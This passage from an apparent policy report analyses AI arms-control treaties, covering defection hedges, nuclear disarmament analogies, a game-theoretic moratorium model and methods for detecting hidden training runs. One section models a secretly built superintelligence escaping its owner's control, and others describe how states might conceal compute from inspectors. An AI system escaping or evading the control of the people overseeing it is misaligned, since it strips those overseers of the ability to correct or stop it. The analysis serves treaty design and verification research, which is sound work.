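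Whether this hedge works depends on how much a defector could gain in the meantime. If Mazarr is right that AI will produce military power only slowly, there would be time to catch up. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog critique of Rideout, argues that resilience might only postpone defeat if AI can rapidly improve itself. Nobody has evidence that settles this. The hedge is a good plan if a lead of several months is tolerable, but it fails if such a lead is decisive, which is the case that supporters of MAIM and of MIRI's draft worry about most.

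The critique also argues that if outsiders can't reliably tell when a rival is nearing AGI, they may struggle to spot a dangerous military application early enough to counter it. That is fair, but some military applications are easier to detect than AGI. A general capability may exist only as a file, whereas a new submarine-hunting force usually needs sensors, vessels and exercises at sea. The objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which need none of these. The critique predicts, too, that duplicate sites and extra security would slow American research. They probably would to some extent, and a government that wants this protection would have to accept the delay.

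### Promising restraint

A state that can recover from anything may frighten its rival. Patell and Guest try to reduce this fear by asking how the United States could promise not to "trample" other countries, meaning to threaten their survival with a decisive advantage gained from AI. Under their proposal, the United States would restrict what it could do with its lead for the sake of its own safety, but it wouldn't have to slow down or share that lead.

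They identify two obstacles. The power-shift problem is that a penalty that matters to the United States today might be trivial to a United States with powerful AI. A trillion-dollar fine, for example, might mean little to a country whose economy was growing several times faster than before. The type-shift problem is the risk that a government's aims will change.

Patell and Guest first consider costly signals, which use different kinds of cost to show a state's intentions or change its incentives. They find that the most obvious kind, spending money or effort now to show good faith, works badly in this case. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to any American government, and an aggressive one would gain another 100 by dominating its rivals later. If each spends 40 on looking peaceful, the restrained government ends up 10 ahead and the aggressive one 110 ahead. Both would pay, so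 the rival learns nothing from the payment. A series of future payments has the same defect if the government must make them regardless of how it behaves.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is more useful. In the example, it would have to exceed 100. Public promises create such a penalty, because a leader who breaks one may lose support at home and trust abroad. Patell and Guest doubt that this penalty would be large enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit, and a dominant United States might no longer need other countries' trust.

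They find an escrow more promising. A third party would hold something valuable that the United States would forfeit by breaking its word. For example, the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The arrangement could last indefinitely, since the United States could keep using the chips. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough, and a state with a decisive advantage might take them back. The host could try to destroy the chips first, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the escrow at the same time.

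Foreclosure guarantees go further by making trampling very difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI that lacked dangerous abilities or refused to use them even if the government ordered it to. It might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

The difficulties are severe. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. A rival would need proof about every US system it knew of, and proof that the US had no secret ones. Even a harmless system might invent a technology that someone could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee that lasted through every later generation of AI might also lock in a mistake that people could no longer correct.

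Patell and Guest regard escrow and active shields as speculative, and think the US is very unlikely to accept them today. For the near term they suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. One earlier bill required consultation with Congress before combat that involved members of the armed forces and was likely to last more than a week. A similar rule might not cover an attack by AI systems, which might involve no soldiers and end in a day. New rules could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the US expected to have such weapons soon.

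They think any one of these measures would probably not be enough, but that several together might reassure a rival that is already unsure whether America could or would dominate it. This claim is reasonable and modest. In the opening case, restraint could make the follower less likely to defect out of fear of what the former leader would do with its preparations, but it would not dissuade a follower that wanted dominance for itself.

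### Telling a hedge from breakout

A state would need reserve chips and a skilled research team to break the agreement. Rivals can most easily recognise a state's preparations as a hedge if they would help it recover from a rival's defection but would not help it defect.

| Hedge | Effect on the owner's breakout time | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring of the rival | None | Little need to check |
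| Offline copies of permitted models | Little | Which models the owner has declared |
| Defences against AI-enabled attacks | Little | Civil defences, but few secret military ones |
| Hardened data centres | Little, but harder for others to interrupt | Location, size and power use |
| Reserve chips at home | Shortens it | How many there are and whether they are running |
| Reserve chips in a third country | Shortens it only while the host allows their use | The host's records |
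| Retained research teams | Shortens it | Where people work, but not what they know |

Monitoring is the easiest hedge to justify, and it is the only one that can shorten the delay in detecting a violation, so a government with a limited budget should probably pay for it first. Civil defences come next, because a rival has little reason to fear better security at American power stations unless it plans to attack them.

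Reserve chips cause more trouble because they also shorten their owner's breakout time. If the state with 100,000 chips adds another 100,000 in reserve, its breakout time falls from about 290 days to 145. A rival that needed 90 days to notice would then have 55 days to respond, down from 200. The rival might build an equal reserve, but this wouldn't improve recovery, because with equal chips the defector's lead still depends only on how long the other side takes to notice and restart. Both sides would also have less time for diplomacy.

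If the reserve were stored disconnected, under seals that inspectors check, crews would have to connect the chips before using them, and a rival that saw this would have some warning. A third country could provide more warning by holding the chips, much as in the escrow proposal. But measures that reassure a rival often make a hedge less useful to its owner. A frightened host, for example, might refuse to switch the chips on when the owner needed them most.

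Japan's plutonium shows the limits of such measures. Japan has about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium from its civil nuclear programme, enough for thousands of bombs. International inspectors monitor what is in the country, and Britain and France hold about four fifths of the total, but Chinese officials have still complained repeatedly about the stock. Inspections can show that a state hasn't diverted its reserve, but they may not persuade a suspicious neighbour that it never will.

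A government must also know what its own companies are doing before it can prove anything to others. Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon make this point with a formal model in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026). In the model, two states first choose how closely to oversee their own AI industries, then repeatedly decide whether to comply, race openly or cheat. Sytsma and Moon recommend registers of computing power, licences and audits of data centres as part of national security. A reserve of chips declared on such a register would look quite different from an undeclared one that inspectors found by accident. Roberts feared that states losing faith in an agreement would stay in it publicly and secretly develop weapons as insurance. Their rivals would have no way, and no reason, to distinguish this from ordinary cheating.

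Research teams are the hardest case because inspectors can't seal what people know. A state could keep its experts busy with testing and safety research, and let foreign scientists visit or work alongside them. This would make a sudden transfer to secret work easier to notice. But the same people could restart a forbidden project within weeks, which is why the state would keep them. Dispersing the team would reassure the rival more, but bring back the 120-day delay that the hedge was supposed to remove.

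## The argument that deep limits make defection more dangerous

Hedges matter more the more deeply an agreement cuts forces. If a treaty leaves both sides with large forces, each can withstand a surprise violation while it rebuilds. After a total ban, the first state to rebuild may face no one able to resist it. Some strategists therefore think a ban can be less stable than a balance of large forces.

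Suppose a treaty lets two countries keep 5,000 nuclear warheads each, and one of them hides another 50. If every hidden warhead destroyed one of the rival's, the rival would still have 4,950, far more than it needs to devastate the cheat's cities. If the limit were 100, the same attack would leave the rival 50, which would probably still deter the cheat. But if the treaty had abolished nuclear weapons, the cheat would have 50 and the rival none. The cheat could threaten cities or destroy the factories where the rival hoped to rebuild. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* calls this an "extraordinary advantage" for whoever kept hidden weapons or material.

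Fifty warheads would not be hard to hide. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. When the US government published an inventory of its plutonium in 1996, 2.8 tonnes were unaccounted for, enough for several hundred bombs. Measurement errors and waste probably explain most of the gap, but a foreign inspector would have had to trust the government on that.

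The danger starts well before the limit reaches zero. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling asked how a limit on missiles would affect the temptation to attack first. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker could cut a force of 200 to about 100 by firing one missile at each. Cutting a force of 400 to the same level would take two missiles per target, and a force of 800 would take three.

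| Missiles allowed on each side | Missiles the attacker must fire | Missiles it must hide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | None |
| 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

An attacker would have to cheat on an enormous scale at a limit of 800, but not at all at a limit of 200. The arithmetic assumes that each missile carries one warhead and that the attacker can find the missiles it needs to destroy. Missiles with several warheads, which came later, made attack easier, and submarines made it harder. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling argued that the "level" of armament was the wrong measure and that arms control need not mean fewer weapons.

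### The race to rearm

In "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1962), Schelling argued that disarmed countries would still depend on deterrence, because each could rearm. He returned to the problem in *Arms and Influence* (1966), and Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reprints long extracts. He wrote that the United States in September 1939 was close to total disarmament by the standards of 1944. It had almost none of the munitions its forces would later use, but this only delayed its part in the war.

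If two countries have disarmed, a small lead in rebuilding warheads could decide a nuclear war between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one needs 60 days to build 30 warheads and the other needs 90. The faster country would have a monopoly for a month, whereas a month's head start in production would hardly matter between two countries with 5,000 warheads each. If the slower country saw work begin, its best chance would be to attack the other's plants before day 60, and conventional explosives or sabotage might be enough. The faster country would expect this and might bomb first. Schelling compared nuclear facilities in such a war to the king in chess, since each side would put their protection and capture above everything else.

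He didn't think an international force would solve the problem. He thought its threat to use nuclear weapons against a major country that had begun to rearm would have "very low" credibility. The same doubt applies to the attacks that MIRI's draft agreement authorises against a superpower.

By 2009 the abolition of nuclear weapons was a serious subject again. Four American statesmen, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, had called for it, and President Barack Obama had adopted the goal. Schelling complained that hardly anyone had asked whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. He thought that "having the bomb" was a matter of timing, and that a useful answer to whether a government had it would list how many weapons it could produce by what date. In 1976 he had drawn a comparison with Switzerland, which had no real army but could have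 one tomorrow if it decided today.

In his view, a responsible government would keep some fissile material for an emergency and assume that others had done the same. When a major war threatened, they would all race to build nuclear weapons. The winner might bomb its rivals' facilities and demand surrender, or threaten to bomb them unless its inspectors were allowed to search for and dismantle everything. He expected former nuclear powers to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" and lists of each other's facilities to attack, and to run practice drills. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. He thought large reductions in the American and Russian arsenals made sense, and objected only to eliminating the last weapons.

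He also imagined a calmer outcome, in which the rivals quickly negotiated a "rearmament agreement". Each would build a small deterrent force, watched by the inspectors who had policed disarmament. Negotiators could put a similar plan into an AI treaty from the start, so that if the limits collapsed, both sides would raise training to an agreed level under the existing inspections. This would not stop a state that wanted to dominate, but it might help if both states were resuming work out of fear of each other.

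### Whether the capacity to rebuild could keep the peace

The American writer Jonathan Schell accepted that states could always rebuild nuclear weapons, and used this to argue for abolishing them. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which the nuclear powers would destroy their arsenals but keep an agreed ability to rearm within weeks. A state that cheated would know that its monopoly would be short. "Blueprint would deter blueprint," as he put it. He would also have let states keep defences against nuclear attack, so that a state with a few hidden bombs could not be sure they would get through.

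Weaponless deterrence works only if the capacity to rebuild can survive an attack. A country that had secretly kept 50 warheads could easily destroy ten factories, though probably not 200 scattered workshops whose locations it didn't know. But a rival also needs assurance that the workshops aren't being used to cheat, and inspectors couldn't check secret sites.

In 1995 Michael Mazarr, who later criticised MAIM and proposed Resilient Equilibrium, suggested a less drastic version called virtual nuclear arsenals. States would give up assembled weapons but keep the parts in separate, monitored storage, and could reassemble them in days or weeks. If other states can rebuild quickly, a cheat can do less with its monopoly. But Schelling disliked similar plans to separate warheads from missiles, because they gave an attacker more ways to disable a weapon. It could destroy the warhead, the missile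 or the means of joining them, and inspections would prevent states from keeping the storage sites secret. Sealed reserves of AI chips would have the same weakness, since an attacker could hit the chips, the empty data centre meant for them or its power supply.

Knowledge and civil nuclear industries would outlast any ban on nuclear weapons, so George Perkovich and James Acton asked in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008) how governments could manage the remaining capacity to rebuild. A standby programme might discourage cheating, but it would also keep weapons laboratories open and give other countries a reason to want their own. Christopher Ford, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, thought the capacity to rebuild was worth considering as a way to deter breakout from abolition. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings in 2012, said an abolition treaty would need clear rules on how major powers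 could rearm after a violation.

Others thought Schelling had exaggerated the danger. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that governments would weigh the drawbacks of rearming and could resist the urge to strike first. Some supporters of abolition add that Schelling imagined a world without the weapons but with the same politics. They argue that countries would reach zero through many small steps, each of which would have to make them feel safer, so by the end they would trust each other far more than the superpowers did in 1962.

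That may well be true on the day the last warhead is dismantled. But a government planning for a rival's defection also has to consider later years, when new leaders or a new dispute may have destroyed the trust. Neither side has much evidence, because no group of rival nuclear powers has ever abolished its weapons, and Schelling's nervous world and Schell's calm one are both careful thought experiments.

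### Aschenbrenner's argument about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate would also realise that whichever fell a few months behind might never catch up. Either could break out of the treaty, he thought, by racing through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. Each would be tempted to do this and would fear that the other was about to.

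He wrote that arms control "seems extremely unstable" if the race is tight, "at least in the early phase around superintelligence", which is a narrower claim than people sometimes attribute to him. In a footnote, he compared this with nuclear weapons. Arms control in the 1980s left the superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a crash programme by either would not have changed much, whereas a limit of zero warheads would have been unstable. He applied the same reasoning to AI, provided that "mere months of lead" would be decisive.

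The footnote makes two arguments: very low limits are unstable, and any limit is unstable while technology is changing fast. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, cited as evidence, supports only the second. The treaty let Britain and the United States keep about 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, which was far from disarmament. Japan still gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, as the treaty allowed. If fast change is the main problem, raising the limits on AI would not solve it.

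Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to build a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years and then offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and proliferation. Because of the commitment problem, China would have little reason to trust those promises. Aschenbrenner also expected enormous incentives to strike first in the early period, and warned that China could steal the key algorithms unless American companies greatly improved their security. In the opening case, the follower has already caught up, so the former leader has no lead to bargain with. His argument then gives the former leader a reason to distrust the treaty but no safe alternative.

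*Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary published by the Lowy Institute, reaches a similar conclusion, but it relies on Tan's "suicide region", which assumes that a rival will never wait. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* instead questions whether breakout would be easy. A superintelligence project would use so much power that rivals would probably notice, and they could track the movements of well-known researchers. Like supporters of MAIM, the article argues that rivals might attack such a project before it finished. This is a good argument against racing, but it is also Schelling's argument against zero, because a state suspected of breaking a ban would also risk being attacked.

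### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The closest AI equivalent of 50 hidden warheads is a secret data centre, or a forbidden model that a state trained before the agreement and never declared. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips would add 1% to a lawful stock of a million. Under MIRI's draft, which allows no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, the same cluster might be the most powerful unmonitored one in the world.

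Unlike a warhead, though, a cluster has to produce something before it is useful. At the speeds in the opening example, a cheat with only 10,000 chips would need about eight years for a forbidden training run, unless it found better algorithms. A deep limit on chips therefore makes cheating more valuable but also much slower, which gives the other side more time to detect it. A hidden model is more like a warhead, since its owner could use it at once. The worst design may be a strict ban on training that leaves large stocks of chips intact, because a defector could gain a great deal quickly.

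AI also has no obvious equivalent of the stable balance at 5,000 warheads. Extra warheads stop mattering once each side can destroy the other, but nobody knows of a point at which making AI more capable stops being useful. If a few months' lead would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner supposes, it could be just as decisive between two countries with huge lawful AI programmes. Both countries would also start closer to superintelligence, so breakout would take less time.

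Finally, an AI ban would leave nuclear weapons in place, so the victim of cheating would still have some defence. Delaney thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed and intervened. Governments can keep their nuclear command systems disconnected from outside networks. He expects that swarms of tiny drones sent to block missile launchers would miss enough of them to leave perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to find submarines and stop missiles. If Delaney is right, a secret AI programme would give a defector much less of an advantage than 50 secret warheads would in a disarmed world.

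### A model of a moratorium

Unlike a hidden warhead, a secretly built superintelligence could also escape and kill its owner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around this difference to find out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until people can build it safely.

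The model has two players, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A state that pauses and still wins keeps control. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states receive −C, so when C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

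Let s be the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and L the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps, and a state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B. Pausing is then the better choice against a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)L / (1 − s) − 1

and against a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)L / (1 − s) − 1

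B equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. At exact parity, L is 0.5, and the three combinations Roussel and colleagues plot give these thresholds for C.

| W | σ | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.59, because each gains by racing regardless of what the other does. Both pause if C is above 8.86. Between those values, each wants to do the same as the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

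Suppose C is 2. If the Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will pause even though the Laggard races. At parity, the Laggard will pause if the Frontrunner does. In this model, catching up makes the follower more willing to keep a moratorium, because it now has an even chance of a safe win and racing would put that at risk, but it makes the former leader less willing. This reverses the opening case and suggests that a government should watch its own temptation to leave the moratorium at parity as closely as its rival's.

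The model's only choices are racing and pausing, so it can't directly compare a ban with a moderate cap. It does show that deeper limits have two opposing effects. If a ban increased a successful cheat's advantage, raising W from 0.7 to 1, the threshold for keeping a mutual pause would nearly double, from 0.81 to 1.59. If the ban also removed enough chips to halve B, the threshold would fall to 0.76.

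A "pause" here is also milder than a permanent ban, because one state still wins safely in the end, so at parity each expects half the prize. If the ban lasted forever and each state valued it at only 0.3, C would have to exceed about 3.2 instead of 1.59. A government that put the chance of losing control at 5% instead of 15% would need a C of about 2.9.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration by 28 countries and President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the same year. This is weak evidence of what the leaders who would have to decide believe, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and most of the polling is American. The model also assumes that C is the same for both states, so it doesn't cover a defector that no longer shares its rival's fear.

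The model contains no inspections, no chance of detection and no penalty for cheating. Roussel and colleagues mention verification only in a footnote, as a practical obstacle. In one respect this makes the result stronger, because the model treats a state that secretly races while its rival pauses like any other racer. If C is above the first threshold, cheating is therefore against a state's interest even when nobody can detect it. But each state must still worry that the other has judged the risks differently. With C at 2 and the values in the table's first row, a state at parity should keep pausing only if it thinks the chance that its rival is secretly racing is below about 21%. With C at 5, it can tolerate a chance of up to 80%. Reliable inspections would matter most when C is 2, because a fairly small suspicion is then enough to end the moratorium.

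## Whether a violation would be detected in time

Inspections can sustain a moratorium only if they would detect a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Within the breakout time, someone has to detect the violation, officials have to judge the evidence, leaders have to choose a response, and the response has to take effect. Daley calls the discovery of a forbidden training run "information, not a warning" if monitors find it only after the rival has finished the model and copied it.

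### How long a hidden training run would take

Suppose a state secretly starts a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a tenth the size of the forbidden run in the opening example. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, almost the same as the chips in that example. At 40% of that speed, the run would take 29 days on 100,000 chips, 292 days on 10,000 and eight years on 1,000.

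MIRI's draft agreement allows five days for an explanation and one day to admit inspectors, but its articles on disputes and inspections set no deadline for the council's decision between those steps. If the council decided at once, the inspection took two days, the injured government needed five days to choose a response, and the response took three, the whole process would take 16 days. The table shows how much time that would leave for detecting the run.

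| H100 chips | Length of run | Latest useful detection | Length after a tenfold efficiency gain | Latest useful detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Day 13 | 3 days | None |
| 10,000 | 292 days | Day 276 | 29 days | Day 13 |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Nearly 8 years | 292 days | Day 276 |

At today's efficiency, monitors would have nine months to find a site with 10,000 chips but less than two weeks to find one with 100,000. If the defector still had to build the larger site, monitors would have about four more months, even if construction matched the fastest pace so far. Construction is also easier to see than computation. American satellites, for instance, found the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk years before it could have worked.

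If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall tenfold in about two years. It could also fall much faster. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. After a tenfold gain, a state with 100,000 hidden chips could finish its training run before it had to answer the complaint.

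Scher and colleagues seem to have applied a similar test to the first months of their agreement. Their draft would require every cluster above 10,000 H100s to be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. Each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size, running at full speed, could complete a training run at the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. The largest sites are an exception because 100,000 chips could reach the cap in a few hours.

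Passing the cap wouldn't be dangerous in itself, because companies had already trained models beyond it by 2025. A low cap leaves more time to detect a violation, because a state would have to train far beyond it to build a dangerous model. With 10,000 chips running at 40% of full speed, a state would pass the cap of 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need another 289 days to reach 10^26.

### Why breakout could be faster than the arithmetic suggests

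The calculation assumes that the defector starts from scratch, but a careful defector would not. If it had done 90% of the training before signing the agreement, it could finish the rest in three days on 100,000 chips. It could also prepare its data and test its software lawfully, so that the forbidden run would work the first time.

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, doesn't need a training run. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each would fill two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in under half an hour. The thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its owner needed to train it.

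A state could also get more out of a model it already owns lawfully by giving it more computing time for each problem or running thousands of copies on AI research. Inspectors may find this harder to police than training. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so slow cables could limit a cluster to running existing models. But those models could still do forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement looks weaker now that AI coding agents do so much of the engineering at AI companies.

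Training compute is a reasonable measure of breakout time for a state that has to build a new model from scratch, but it gives only an upper limit for a state that has prepared well, which could break out much sooner.

### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors would probably start by taking inventories of chips, because few companies can make chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore think inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that worked, inspectors would only have to search for hidden chips once, when the agreement began.

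That first search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch has matched just 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites it could verify from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could complete the run of 10^26 FLOP in three days, but they would need more than a gigawatt of power, and the missing chips probably belong to many owners.

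Power use and cooling are the main physical signs of a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. These signs are much weaker at smaller sites.

| H100 chips | What outsiders might see | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Power lines and cooling for at least 100 megawatts | High, and the site is difficult to conceal |
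| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | Good, unless the owner conceals it |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | Much lower |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

Koopmanschap and Barten base the second row partly on a test of a classifier that looks for data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four that used less. This is only one study. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but no one was trying to hide the sites in the test.

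Satellite images are still valuable because a rival can collect them without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on building permits and company statements. Electricity records can support the images, but many ordinary businesses also use large, steady amounts of power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use hundreds of megawatts. Scher and colleagues would also send inspectors to aluminium smelters to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. A state could also avoid the public grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for a very large cluster.

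*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that no single method would reliably find a data centre on the seabed, and that monitors would have the best chance of finding one while crews were building or maintaining it.

With on-chip attestation, each chip would produce a cryptographic record of its work, which inspectors could check without seeing the model or the data. This could eventually replace many visits to declared sites. It would do little to find a secret site, because the owner wouldn't submit the records. Scher and colleagues consider the technology immature. Current chips would need new firmware, which their owners could refuse to install, and a government could probably defeat the chips' security. Until the technology improves, they want either continuous physical access for inspectors to large clusters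 or the chips kept switched off.

Inspectors could settle most cases quickly once they had a site to visit, because they would recognise racks of AI chips once inside. Under MIRI's draft, the other side could watch the site during the 24 hours before inspectors arrived and search anyone leaving it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests using cameras at declared data centres to check that nobody removes chips and that builders don't add hidden rooms. It also suggests looking for implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather forecasts. It warns that inspections would have difficulty detecting a well-hidden site with good security, or training spread over many small clusters.

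Whistleblowers can reveal a site that has no visible signature. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful at every size down to 16 chips, but rate satellites only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips. If 200 people work on a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. If the government chooses its staff carefully and cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. The lower figure may be closer to the truth for a determined state, since thousands of people worked in the Soviet biological weapons programme and it stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

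Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors using all the methods together could still find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if the owners didn't try to hide them. If they did try, nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

At today's efficiency, that leaves fairly little room to cheat undetected. A state with 10,000 chips would have to hide them for nearly ten months, and one using a site small enough to escape the satellites would need years. The most worrying case is a hidden site with close to 100,000 chips, which would be fast but hard to conceal. After a hundredfold efficiency gain, which would take about four years at the current rate, a state could complete an equivalent run in a month with only 1,000 chips. Monitoring that works when an agreement begins could therefore fail within a few years, unless the agreement also slowed research into better algorithms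 or monitoring improved as quickly.

### What inspections give away

More inspections would help, but the inspected state might have good reasons to refuse them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman used this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The trade-off is hardest when satellites aren't enough and inspectors have to enter sites where permitted and forbidden work could take place side by side.

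An inspector checking a Chinese data centre would learn where it was, how its chips were connected and which power lines supplied it. The inspector might also learn that it processed military intelligence. This information would help the United States verify the agreement, but it would be just as useful for planning an attack. China would have even more reason to worry if it knew that the United States was preparing offensive options in case the agreement failed.

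Suppose the United States would trust an agreement only if it could inspect 60 Chinese sites, but China thinks opening more than 40 would leave it too exposed. The two countries could fail to agree even if both wanted the limit and intended to keep it. If better satellites cut the American requirement to 30 sites, the two countries could reach a deal.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this trade-off is harder for some technologies than others. One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If its use is widespread, inspectors looking for one violation will see many unrelated secrets.

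| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: states can often rely on satellites | Warships: states can manage with limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states need close inspections but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons and drones: agreements have rarely emerged |

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the bottom right corner, which they call the "dead zone", according to the editors' introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable by enforcing common standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from profitable markets.

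The cartel would suit a limit on military uses of AI better than a limit on what AI can do. A superintelligence trained by a commercial laboratory would endanger its rivals even if it were labelled civilian. An agreement on training compute may also avoid the worst of the dead zone, because inspectors would only have to measure the amount of computation, not its purpose. Daley puts large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, since they are conspicuous but have many uses.

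### Whether better analysis would help

Better technology could ease the trade-off by letting monitors learn more from fewer visits, but Daley argues in his August 2026 essay that it could also worsen it. The AI that helps monitors spot a forbidden run could also help them infer other things from the same data. Harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a war. The other side could also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better systems.

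In the earlier example, better satellites reduced the number of sites the United States needed to inspect from 60 to 30. But if better analysis also let American inspectors learn twice as much at each site, China might cut the number it is willing to open from 40 to 20, and the deal would be impossible again.

Daley thinks the fear of spying and doubts about compliance could reinforce each other. The inspected state restricts its data because it fears spying, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which politicians decided how much doubt was acceptable. In early 1963, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, which seismologists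 couldn't always tell from earthquakes. The United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley shows how such a loop could arise, but not that it usually would. Satellites made some missile agreements possible because they let each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. Better analysis is most likely to help an agreement if it uses images that a state can't stop its rival from taking, and more likely to cause trouble if it depends on data that the state has to hand over.

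Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability, meaning that monitoring equipment would separate information about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state could check what had left the building. He says researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but he calls it "conjecture" whether this could work against a hostile government. He also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods before negotiators take fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades doing similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and he thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

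### Acting on an uncertain warning

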